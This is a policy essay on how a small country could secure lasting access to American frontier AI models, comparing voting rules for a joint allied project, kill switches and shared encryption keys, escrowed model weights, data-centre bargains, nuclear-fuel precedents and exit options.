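The United States would own 52% of the project. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so it could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, so it could block them.

It's less clear that the United States would need anyone's help to pass a major decision. If all 100 percentage points carried votes, it would need another 14.7. The eight allied founders could supply them with only a third of a point to spare, so if one refused, the United States might need votes from other shareholders. Those shareholders could also supply all the missing votes without the founders. If the United States received all the votes in the reserved 10% and the 23% for sale, it would have 85% even with every founding ally opposed.

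If *N* of the 100 points of ownership carry no votes, the American share of the remaining votes is 52 ÷ (100 − *N*), which reaches two thirds when *N* is 22.

| What carries votes | Total votes | American share | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Everything except the reserved 10 | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Everything except 22 points that companies have bought | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
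| Everything except 12 points that companies have bought and the reserved 10 | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| The founders' shares and the reserved 10, before any sales | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The founders' shares only, before any sales | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

MacAskill's outline doesn't settle whether the reserved shares carry votes. He says that votes follow equity, which suggests that these shares do, but he also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and the countries holding them wouldn't be members. If the reserved shares don't carry votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for sale to give the United States two thirds of the vote.

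The table also assumes that unsold shares don't vote, as is usual in a company. If they don't, the United States would control major decisions from the first day, and its partners would gain influence only as other countries bought in. During that period, the project might make its most important choices, such as which company trains the system and which values it should have.

MacAskill's main text prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five allies, however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. If the eight allies divided their shares equally, four of them could do so while owning only 7.5% of the project.

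The draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this requirement and specifies only a threshold of two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but it seriously weakens the allies, because all eight together might be unable to stop the United States, whereas four could do so with the requirement in place.

Intelsat's formula would also have avoided the problem. It required a set margin of votes beyond the largest member's own, so selling non-voting shares to companies couldn't have removed the need for partners. A joint AI project could require, for example, that a third of the votes outside the United States support every major decision, no matter who bought the rest.

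### What the partners would get to vote on

A rule about major decisions protects partners only on the matters it covers. MacAskill's main text lists the basic aims and limits built into the AI, the release of model weights, and the timing of deployment. The draft treaty adds the choice of contractor, the transfer of intellectual property, the exclusion of members, which countries are in good standing, amendments, and enforcement.

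Neither list includes starting a training run. It's also unclear whether "deployment" covers using a model for AI research inside the project, which could increase the project's power faster than any public release. If it doesn't, the United States could order such use by simple majority.

Withdrawing a model isn't on the lists either. The draft requires two thirds of the votes to declare that Tolvia is no longer in good standing, which gives its hospitals some protection. But the United States could apparently use an ordinary majority to withdraw the model the hospitals use, even while Tolvia remained in good standing. Partners who worry about losing access should ask for withdrawals to count as major decisions, with a separate rule for short emergency stops.

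Requiring a two-thirds vote for enforcement protects small members from sanctions that a bare majority might impose. But the United States could block any such vote, so the project could never use one to enforce its rules against its strongest member. The United States could also block any amendment the allies later proposed to fix this rule.

### Belfield's partnership without votes

Haydn Belfield's alternative, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", would give the allies no formal votes. Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted partly by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, and he expects Washington to accept neither outcome. He thinks it more likely that American officials would notify and consult the allies and then decide.

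The members of his project would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, together with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the main American AI developers. He expects the computing clusters to be in the United States, with American agencies running their security. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 warplane. Partners in that programme are placed in one of three tiers by how much they pay, and their tier affects the technology they receive, the contracts they can bid for and their place in the queue for aircraft, with the United States first.

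Belfield argues that, under this design, the United States would have to keep most of its allies broadly content because they could withdraw their chips, money and researchers. He thinks they might even build a rival project together, though he calls this very much a second-best option and doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection for it.

As with any chip embargo, though, the threat covers only future shipments. Belfield's plan partly deals with this by expanding the project in stages. The partners would first pay for a pilot, then decide whether to buy each new generation of chips, so they could object before every large purchase. This works while the project needs new chips from them. It would fail if one generation proved powerful enough to make the next unnecessary, or if American factories became able to make the next generation.

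Under Belfield's plan, allies also seem to have little more than they had in the summer of 2026, when they kept cooperating after Washington cut off their access. They would get earlier information and a regular place to complain, while MacAskill's founders could formally block certain decisions. MacAskill's plan requires much more of the United States, so Belfield's may be easier to achieve, although Belfield rates an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely national one.

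### What could stop the host from ignoring a vote

Suppose the founders vote against deploying a new system and the American president orders the project to deploy it anyway. The engineers are in Virginia, and American police can enter the building. A treaty makes the order unlawful internationally, but it doesn't physically prevent the deployment.

MacAskill proposes physical safeguards for this situation. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. The draft treaty provides for dividing the data centres, but not for the switches or the encryption.

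If the data centres are divided between the United States and its allies, a US seizure of the American half would leave the allies with the rest. The United States would lose the use of those data centres, which German or Japanese police could protect. This raises the penalty for breaking the agreement, but perhaps not by enough. The American half would still be very large, and American companies own most of the world's other AI compute, which Washington could requisition.

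Hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee control over it, either. If an American contractor ran the data centre in Germany, the US government could order the contractor to stop serving Germans, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026. The allied half needs staff who can keep it running without instructions or software from the United States.

A kill switch could use a signed shutdown command instead of explosives, but the host could block the command by cutting the cable. Belfield describes a sturdier mechanism, intended for chips smuggled abroad. A small processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed certificate from an outside party, and without it the chip would slow down or stop. If every founder of a joint project had to renew the certificate each day, cutting the cable would shut the project down.

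He also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. This would give the founders a technical veto over training, which MacAskill's voting rules don't provide. Engineers still have to develop such features and build them into new generations of chips without making them too costly or insecure, so a project that started soon might have to do without them at first.

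### How nine governments can share one key

The encryption would rely on threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

In the simplest case, any two of three people can recover a secret, such as the number 7. Someone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). The person who has only (1, 10) can't tell where the line crosses the axis, because lines of every slope pass through that point. Any two people can draw the line through their points, follow it to the axis and read off 7.

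For six of nine, the line becomes a curve with six unknown numbers:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret and the other five numbers are random. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points give six equations, enough to find *s*, but five are consistent with any value of *s*. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than six points give no information about *s*. Because model weights fill very large files, the project would probably encrypt them with a short key and split only the key this way.

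The result is very different from that under the voting rules. Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of those leave out the United States. Any of the 28 could unlock the weights and, with half of the data centres outside American territory, might also be able to run the model.

| Action | Who can take it | Can the United States stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary decision | The United States alone | Yes |
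| Make a major decision, under the main text | The United States, five other founders and two thirds of the votes | Yes |
| Unlock the stored weights | Any six founders | No |
| Shut down the data centres | Any one founder | No |

If the allies had equal shares, six of them would together own about 11% of the project. They would have no legal right to use the model against American wishes, but they would have the key. The United States is unlikely to accept this. It could ask for the key to be split into two parts, with the United States holding one and any five of the eight allies able to recover the second. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five allies, the same founders whose approval MacAskill requires for a major decision.

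That change would also disadvantage the allies, because the United States could withhold its part of the key and keep everyone else from restarting the model after a shutdown. The original six-of-nine design prevents this lockout but lacks the protection from the allies that the two-part key gives Washington. Negotiators would have to decide which protection mattered more, and the American side would have most of the bargaining power.

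Sharing a key doesn't ensure that its holders vote before using it. Six leaders could unlock the weights after a telephone call. The project would need sealed equipment that combined the key shares only for an authorised purpose, because anyone who sees the complete key once can use it again.

### Seizure and copying

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them, at least inside its chips, to answer a question. If six founders unlock a model to serve hospitals and American officers later take over the Virginia data centre, the officers won't need the key because the model is already running.

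The allies would then have to rely on the kill switches. With daily certificates, the machines might run for up to another day. A government that had planned the seizure would try to bypass the certificates first, and its engineers would have physical access to the chips. Shorter-lived certificates would leave less time to use the system, but they would also make it more likely that a broken connection would interrupt the service.

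The allies might find it hard to press the switch even if it worked, because doing so would end their own access and anger the country that defends some of them. Once Washington had taken the system, they would have less to lose, so their threat to press it would be more believable, but the switch might no longer work. A president who expected them to hesitate for a day could see the delay as a chance to seize the system.

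Copying the weights is hard to undo because shutting down the project's machines doesn't erase a copy stored elsewhere. The project can make copying slower by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If the weights filled two terabytes, sending them at one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, which is still enough for a lot of text, it would take about six months. This limit doesn't stop an employee with access to the storage from carrying a copy out.

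The riskiest period is probably training, when the weights exist in readable form for months on machines that the contractor operates. MacAskill expects the contractor to be a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would be in roughly Comsat's position, because the partners would approve its work while its own staff operated the system. The partners could insist on placing their own engineers at every site, which would help them notice if someone copied the weights but might not prevent it.

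Even if the weights were perfectly protected, the staff would keep what they had learned. If the United States withdrew from the project and took its engineers with it, they could train a similar model on other American chips. That would take months and a huge amount of compute, so the allies would have some warning. Their best response might be to stop supplying chips.

### When one member can halt everything

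The switches are meant for use against a host that breaks the rules, but every founder would have one and could use it for other reasons. A leader might press it by mistake or in anger, or an intruder might steal the credentials. A founder could also threaten to shut the project down to win an unrelated trade dispute.

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 1% chance per year of wrongly shutting the project down, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Over ten years it's about 60%. If a shutdown required any two founders to act together, the annual chance would fall to about 0.3%.

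Requiring two governments to agree would make the switch less useful in a real emergency, because one would have to persuade another within hours. Washington could also try to dissuade all but one of the allies in advance. Requiring two still seems better than requiring one, at least for a system that hospitals and power grids depend on, because accidents are much more frequent when one government can act alone. The figures would be worse if the same software fault or cyberattack could affect several founders at once.

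MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject switches that cover the whole project. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the damage one founder could do, whether its decision was rash or justified. If the allies owned chips in proportion to their equity, all eight together could disable only a small part of the project.

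Kill switches would make Tolvia's position worse in one respect. One company or its government can now cut off the hospitals, but in the joint project any of nine governments could. Tolvia would have no switch, no part of the key and almost no votes, so each of the nine would dominate it in the sense used here.

The founders could reduce this risk by installing separate switches for training and for existing services. One founder could pause the training of a new model while the hospitals kept using the old one, and a full shutdown would require three founders. But the same chips can often both train models and run services, so a host that had seized the service machines could use them for its own research. The founders would then have to choose between stopping the host and keeping Tolvia's hospitals running, and they would have no obligation to choose the hospitals unless they had promised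 to.

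## Guarantees of access: contracts, reserves and data centres at home

With an access guarantee, Tolvia would not have to win a vote or a hearing each time someone wanted to withdraw the AI model its hospitals use. A supplier can easily make a vague promise of access. It will be more reluctant to accept terms that bind it in a crisis, and even more reluctant to hand over something Tolvia could use if the supplier broke those terms.

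### What the promise has to say

Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The supplier can raise the price or stop offering its full-strength model. It can limit the supply, because serving a frontier model takes scarce chips that the supplier may want for training or for customers at home. Or it can cut the country off. A country that guarded only against a cut-off could suffer much the same damage if the supplier tripled the price or severely slowed the service.

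The table compares wording that leaves the supplier's discretion intact with wording that would limit it. The periods are illustrative.

| Term | Wording that promises little | Wording Tolvia could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Our leading products" | Every model the company sells to American hospitals, by version, and its successors |
| Timing | "As soon as practicable" | Within 30 days of the first American hospital |
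| Price and quantity | "Market rates, subject to availability" | The price American hospitals pay, with a fixed amount of computing capacity reserved |
| Suspension | "For reasons of security" | For a listed breach or a documented danger, with 30 days' notice, or at once for at most 14 days |
| Disputes | "The supplier's decision is final" | An arbitrator whom neither side appoints alone rules within 14 days |

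The timing clause needs careful wording, because some models never go on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so a promise that took effect only on general release would have given Tolvia nothing. Even the firmer wording wouldn't help with a model that only American security agencies could use. Singapore's government seems to be planning for limited access. According to ORF Middle East, one of its ministers told parliament in May 2026 that the government had no direct access to Mythos, and warned people not to assume early access to every frontier model.

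Reserved capacity matters because a supplier can claim a shortage that outsiders can't verify. Leicht compares this to oil exporters, who can always claim some constraint that the contract doesn't cover. Tolvia could ask for a fixed payment whenever the service falls short, whatever the cause, which would at least remove the supplier's reason to invent an excuse.

### Why the company's signature is not enough

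Suppose the company accepts every term in the right-hand column and the US government then issues an order like that of 12 June 2026. Serving Tolvia would then break American law. Contracts usually excuse a party from doing what the law forbids, so Tolvia might not even collect damages.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies' plans for a failed supplier did not cover this case, because the supplier had not failed and could not fix the problem. Customers who bought Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms also lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

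Microsoft has probably gone as far as a company can to guarantee access. *One year on*, a progress report by two of its executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), says its contracts with European governments and the European Commission require it to "promptly and vigorously contest in court" any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Microsoft has also arranged for European partners to keep customers' services running in an emergency. The Stack reported that in 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give those partners the legal right to use it. The executives' report a year later doesn't mention the Swiss copies.

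A promise to sue helps most against a long ban. The June ban ended before a judge had ruled on it, and hospitals would need a system they could use while a case was in court.

Tolvia therefore needs the American government to sign as well, in a form that lasts. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Any ally that had planned around its preferential status lost it after about four months. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo, but Congress can still override an earlier promise with a new law, as it did with nuclear fuel.

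### India's reactors at Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and India agreed to run them on no other fuel. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then barred American nuclear exports to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states unless they opened all their nuclear sites to international inspection, and India refused.

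President Carter approved two further shipments of nuclear fuel to India in 1980. The House of Representatives voted to stop them, but the Senate allowed them by two votes. India maintained that a new American law could not cancel an existing agreement, while many in Congress thought India's 1974 nuclear test had changed the situation. No court or arbitrator decided who was right. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

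The agreement gave India very little protection. India had no agreed judge for disputes and no second supplier, and it had promised not to look for one. The reactors kept running because they were American designs that could use French uranium, and because the United States preferred a French supply contract to an open breach of the agreement. Tolvia might also find a second supplier, but a different AI model may behave differently in every piece of hospital software built on the first.

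### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps a reserve of uranium for countries that lose their supply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for it in 2006 if others gave $100 million. According to Tengrinews, the United States gave nearly $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the first uranium arrived at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, in October 2019. The IAEA estimates that the money will cover the running costs until 2036.

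The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to refuel one large reactor about three times or to power a large city for three years. It could therefore help one or two countries through a gap in supply, but it could not replace a major supplier.

The IAEA publishes the conditions under which a country can buy uranium from its reserve. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply to a power plant, and the country must have failed to get fuel from the market or another state. It must have an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection. Inspectors must have found no diversion of this material in their latest report, and the IAEA's board must have no open question about the country's compliance. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

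Two features of the bank would suit an AI guarantee. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions, so the state that cut off the supply has no veto at that point. The agency also already owns the uranium, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to hand it over. A country that uses the bank gives up little freedom, because it keeps its right to make its own fuel.

India would not have qualified for fuel from the bank in 1978. It lost its American fuel because it refused inspection of all its nuclear sites, which the bank also requires. The reserve protects states that already follow the rules from supply disruptions they didn't cause. An AI version would probably work the same way, so a country that quarrelled with Washington over the rules themselves would get nothing from it.

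There appears to be no public record of any country drawing on the IAEA's fuel bank, which is weak evidence about whether it works. A 2010 IAEA staff memo, quoted by the Arms Control Association, described the bank as "designed to be used rarely", and suppliers may have less reason to cut off a customer who can go elsewhere. But the bank has also never had to handle a request that a powerful state wanted refused.

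### A copy of the weights in a vault

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. For AI, the company would deposit an encrypted copy of each new model's weights, with the software needed to run the model, in a custodian's vault in a country such as Switzerland. The custodian would start the model on its own machines to check that the copy worked. If the company or its government suspended Tolvia's access for more than 14 days without an arbitrator's approval, the custodian would send the model to a secure data centre in Tolvia, and Tolvia would pay the usual fee.

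There seems to be no published scheme for holding model weights in escrow to guarantee access. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow for a different purpose, in which the United States would prove its good intentions by depositing something it would hate to lose. It warns that a state could behave until it got its deposit back and then break its word, and that a state with powerful AI might steal the deposit. Escrow for weights avoids the first problem because the company never needs its copy back, but a state might still steal the weights.

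The larger difficulty is that escrowed models become outdated. Uranium bought in 2019 will still be usable as fuel in 2029, but a model falls further behind newer ones every month. As Leicht writes, "you can't stockpile AI capability". Anyone with enough compute can run the best open-weight model without a guarantee, so an escrowed copy offers better performance only until open-weight models catch up with it.

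Let *L* be the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Let *a* be the number of months by which the escrowed copy trails the frontier on the day of the cut-off, and *d* the months it takes to release and install it. Free models then have to gain *L* − *a* months' worth of progress to catch up. If they improve at a fraction *r* of the frontier's earlier pace, they take (*L* − *a*)/*r* months, and Tolvia spends the first *d* of those waiting. Its period of advantage is

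(*L* − *a*)/*r* − *d*

The simplest case assumes a four-month lag, a copy of the newest model, instant release and an unchanged pace, so the advantage lasts four months. The other rows change those assumptions.

| Case | *L* | *a* | *d* | *r* | Months of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model, released at once | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Copy one month behind, one month to install | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
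| Company deposits late | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight models trail by nine months | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Open-weight models improve at half the pace | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The nine-month lag is the top of the range that Leicht's *Cut Off* gives for "fast followers" such as DeepSeek. If developers stopped publishing weights, the escrowed copy would stay ahead of any freely available model, but would still fall behind the frontier. The calculation also assumes that one scale can measure all abilities, that Tolvia may lawfully use the open-weight models, and that it has the chips to run either those models or the escrowed copy. The lag may well be longer in some fields, such as cyberattack, than in others.

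So an escrowed copy is a poor way to keep up with the frontier. For cyber defence, where Tolvia's attackers may have newer models, it would help for a few months at most.

An escrowed copy makes more sense as a way to avoid a sudden change. Tolvia's hospitals have tested their software with one model, and a free model of equal ability might format a prescription differently or miss a warning the old one caught. If moving safely to another supplier takes six months, the escrowed copy is worth having for those six months, even if free models are just as good from the first day. The copy also needn't be of the newest model. Tolvia could ask for the version its hospitals run, perhaps a year old, which Washington would have less reason to guard.

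A vault still creates another place from which to steal the weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, and a company at the third could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. In 2024 Belfield noted that no AI company had reached that level. A Swiss vault would need better security than those companies had, and so would the data centre in Tolvia once the copy arrived.

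Washington would also have to license each deposit, and it could stop doing so before a planned cut-off. Tolvia would at least notice if a deposit were missed in March, and the hospitals would know to start testing another model before June.

### Leicht's exchange of data centres for access

A state that has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could build its own facilities to run models for government and essential services at a cost of between tens and low hundreds of millions of dollars. Leicht proposes that a US ally offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity to build much larger data centres there. In return, the companies would promise always to supply the ally with their best models.

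Leicht thinks both sides have reasons to keep the bargain. AI companies are so short of compute that Anthropic has looked for capacity at a rival's data centre. If a company broke its promise, the ally could turn off the power to the company's data centre and leave it with a useless building. If the American government ordered a cut-off, it would anger companies with a lot of money at stake abroad.

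The ally therefore holds a hostage of the kind Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and most of that goes on equipment that ages fast. If the site loses 30% of its value a year, it will be worth about $14 billion after three years. To maintain the hostage's value, the ally would need the company to keep adding new chips, and it could require the company to renew its promise of access each time it is granted more electricity.

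Cheap power may also be a weaker offer than it sounds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the cost of data centres in several countries and found that a one-year delay would hurt an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price. A state that offers quick permits and a ready grid connection could therefore bargain better than one that offers subsidies. Tolvia might be able to issue permits quickly, but its small grid would limit the size of the site.

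The threat to turn off the power works less well against a government than against a company, because the ally would be punishing a company that may have wanted to keep serving it. The companies might lobby Washington afterwards, but their support didn't win the allies an exemption in June 2026. The United Arab Emirates had agreed with Washington to host a five-gigawatt AI campus, but the June order covered its users like everyone else's. Most of that campus had not yet been built, so this was not a full test of Leicht's idea. Leicht had asked in *Datacenter Delusions* whether anyone could turn computing power into political power as the oil states did with oil.

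The ally could improve the deal by asking for step-in rights, which let a government take over a site when the operator stops providing the promised service. The company could still erase its model remotely, but the chips would remain. Tolvia could run the escrowed copy on them, which would give the hospitals a working service as long as the data centre had power.

### Forethought's list

In a broader plan, Forethought argues that allied democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. The plan lists several ways to get the United States and its companies to agree, and the first four would start from cooperation.

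| What the ally does | What it holds after a cut-off | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts secure data centres | Power, buildings and perhaps chips | The company can switch off the model from abroad |
| Uses American AI widely | The threat of lost sales | The ally's own services stop first |
| Buys shares in AI companies | The shares | A minority owner can't cancel an export order |
| Backs American foreign policy | Support it can still withdraw | Past support is already spent |

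Wide use is the most doubtful guarantee of access for a small country. If Tolvia pays the company $200 million a year and the company earns $50 billion, then cutting Tolvia off would lose the company 0.4% of its sales, while Tolvia would lose the use of its hospital systems. Wide use looks like a much stronger guarantee for a customer the size of the European Union.

Shares in an American AI company give an ally money rather than access to AI. A $1 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion is only 0.1%, which buys little influence, though it might pay well if AI made the company extremely profitable. The ally could spend the gains on another supplier. But if the company's AI were cut off in many countries, the share price would fall just when the ally needed to sell, and the American government could freeze the holding.

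Forethought accepts that none of this is secure, and wants allies to keep China as a credible alternative, even sending it chips if Washington refused them access. Much later, allies might also demand kill switches on American data centres. The plan conflicts with itself here, because an ally that faithfully backs American policy for years will struggle to convince anyone that it might change sides.

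### Chatham House's written terms

Under "align", one of Chatham House's four strategies for middle powers, a country commits to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Where possible, it should sign a bilateral agreement that sets out each side's obligations, the access guarantee, how data will be handled and the conditions for suspension. It should also bargain with assets such as energy or location when it signs, and keep enough engineers to check foreign systems and switch to others.

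If Washington broke such an agreement, Tolvia would have a legal claim. With written conditions for suspension, it could show exactly which promise the United States had broken, and other countries negotiating their own agreements would take note. But American courts follow a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty, so the claim wouldn't restore the service. Tolvia's engineers might be able to restore it if they had kept a second model ready.

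Chatham House acknowledges that aligning with one superpower is a bet that it will stay willing and able to provide access. The ally may also have to accept that superpower's standards and lose access to its rival's technology. Chatham House's advice on timing seems right, because Tolvia's energy or land is worth most before the company has built there.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes guaranteeing access to chips rather than models. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had certified as regulating frontier AI safely. A country that failed certification could fix its rules and reapply. The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and would need active support from only the United States, Taiwan,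 the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Certification would replace some of the US government's discretion with a published test and an outside judge. It would allow Tolvia to buy, but would not guarantee that anyone would sell at a price it could afford. Belfield expects complaints, particularly from big importers such as Saudi Arabia, that the scheme divides countries unfairly. He answers that American chip controls already apply worldwide, and that his version at least shows a country how to qualify.

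If the promise were broken, the ally would keep the chips it had already received. That is better than a cancelled account, because the chips could run an open-weight or escrowed model for years. They would gradually fall behind, though, and new generations arrive too quickly for stockpiling to be useful. Belfield regards this as a strength because it keeps countries complying, but it also means that Tolvia's guarantee needs constant renewal.

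Belfield proposes on-chip enforcement against smuggling. If one government controlled this mechanism, it could disable the chips meant to protect Tolvia from that same government. The agreement would need to put the mechanism under the agency's control or leave it out of chips that run hospitals.

### Whether these deals deepen dependence

Critics of such deals argue that they tie a country more tightly to the supplier it fears. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which found foreign partners in about 70% of the projects it tracked. Four fifths of those partners were American. The think tank concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Leicht goes further in *The Moonshot*, calling anything short of building one's own frontier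 model "sovereignty theatre" if the frontier matters as much as it seems to and America is as unreliable as it looks.

He may be right about a country that must have the newest model whatever happens. But most states can't build one, and their hospitals will use foreign models with or without a guarantee. For these states, the useful comparison is between depending on foreign models with a guarantee and without one.

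Suppose a cut-off today would do 10 units of economic damage to Tolvia. A deal then leads it to use the model in more places, raising the damage from a cut-off to 15. If the deal includes an escrowed copy of the model and chips to run it, and these offset 8, the net damage is 7 and Tolvia is safer than before. If the deal includes only cheaper access and a promise, the damage is 15 and the critics are right about it. Tolvia can limit the damage by reserving the frontier model for the few jobs that need it. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, even countries that rely on open models may want assured frontier access for a limited set of uses.

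Even with a perfect contract, a customer also depends on the supplier for the values and habits built into the model. Uppsala University (2026), making the case for a multinational AI developer, notes that the developer's members would influence how its models are trained and controlled as well as having access to them.

A clause that limits whom else the ally may deal with is the most likely to do lasting harm. India promised to use only American fuel at its Tarapur nuclear plant, and the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington. An ally that accepts such a clause gives up some of its alternatives in exchange for a promise, and it will need them most if that promise fails.

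## Exit: other suppliers and the right to leave

Tolvia can legally cancel its contract with the American company, but its hospitals will still need a model to read scans and check prescriptions. If no other model works with their software, the health minister will have to go back to the company, probably on worse terms, because the company will know that Tolvia tried to leave and couldn't.

A legal right to withdraw removes the legal penalty for leaving. It doesn't provide a second model, chips to run it, staff who have tested it, or patient records in a format it can read. In Hirschman's terms, the right leaves Tolvia's outside option as poor as before and most of the difficulty of moving in place, so it is of little use to a state that can't manage alone. A state can also have an alternative but no right to use it. India, for example, had promised to buy only American fuel for reactors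 that could run on French uranium. But a state that can manage alone will often find a way around such a promise.

### What outside options buy

*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models how a superpower bargains with other states that hold vetoes. In the model, the superpower's ability to act alone, or with one ally, helps it get agreements that the others would otherwise block.

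A simplified example shows why. Possible responses to a crisis range from 0, doing nothing, to 10, the strong action Washington wants. Another member of the Security Council prefers 2. Doing nothing is two points from its preference, so it accepts anything up to 4 and vetoes anything higher. Now suppose the United States can achieve 10 by acting alone, but the burden of doing so is as bad for it as a response three points weaker. It will then refuse any resolution below 7. The other member prefers 7 to 10, so it agrees to a resolution it would previously have vetoed.

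The superpower usually has to settle for less than it wanted, and doubts about its threat to act alone can hurt everyone. If the other member thinks Washington is bluffing and insists on a resolution at 4, Washington may act alone, although both would have preferred one at 8.

In this model, the strong state has the outside option. In a joint AI project, Washington's ability to build alone would likewise lead allies to accept terms they disliked. To offset this, allies need alternatives of their own that Washington finds credible. Tolvia would therefore benefit from running a few hospitals on a second supplier's AI model, where the first supplier can see it working.

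Lipscy (2015), in *Renegotiating the World Order*, explains why some organisations give dissatisfied members more influence and others don't. In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, wanted more votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It threatened to withhold money from both, and got its way much faster at the World Bank. Many donors can give development aid, so Japan could have spent its money elsewhere. There are few alternatives to the IMF, because managing a financial crisis requires worldwide monitoring, large sums at short notice and political cover for harsh conditions. Because the two institutions are otherwise alike in many ways, Lipscy used them to isolate the effect of competition.

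A body that controlled the only frontier model would resemble the IMF and could ignore Tolvia's complaints for decades. It would have to be more responsive if Tolvia could get a model nearly as good elsewhere.

Being able to leave isn't always enough to force change. The United States paid the largest share of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and in 1984 it demanded more say for big contributors. UNESCO refused, and the Americans left, predicting that their departure would speed up reform. But Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. Brazil left the League of Nations after failing to get a permanent seat on its council, and never returned. Neither country got the change it wanted by threatening to leave, and Tolvia has far less to withdraw than the United States had.

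### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914, or between four and five a year, and finds that withdrawals are often strategic, costly and temporary. Their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), treats exit as a costly way to negotiate changes in an institution, whether a state leaves or other members suspend it.

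An international organisation seldom collapses because one member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawal generally has this effect. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, identifies withdrawal as more dangerous when many members leave or a key member does. So a joint AI project could easily survive losing Tolvia, but might not survive losing the United States. That risk is real, because in January 2026 President Trump ordered American withdrawal from a range of organisations and treaties that he considered contrary to American interests (memorandum cited in United Nations University, 2026).

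Exit clauses are more common in organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity, probably because a weak state wants to be able to leave if others can outvote it. This suggests that Tolvia should ask for an exit clause before it joins a project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes.

### From Symphonie to Ariane

France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie around 1970, and planned to launch them on a European rocket. That rocket kept failing, so they turned to the United States, the only Western country that could launch them. The United States agreed on condition that the satellites remain experimental and carry no commercial traffic in competition with Intelsat. American rockets launched them in December 1974 and August 1975.

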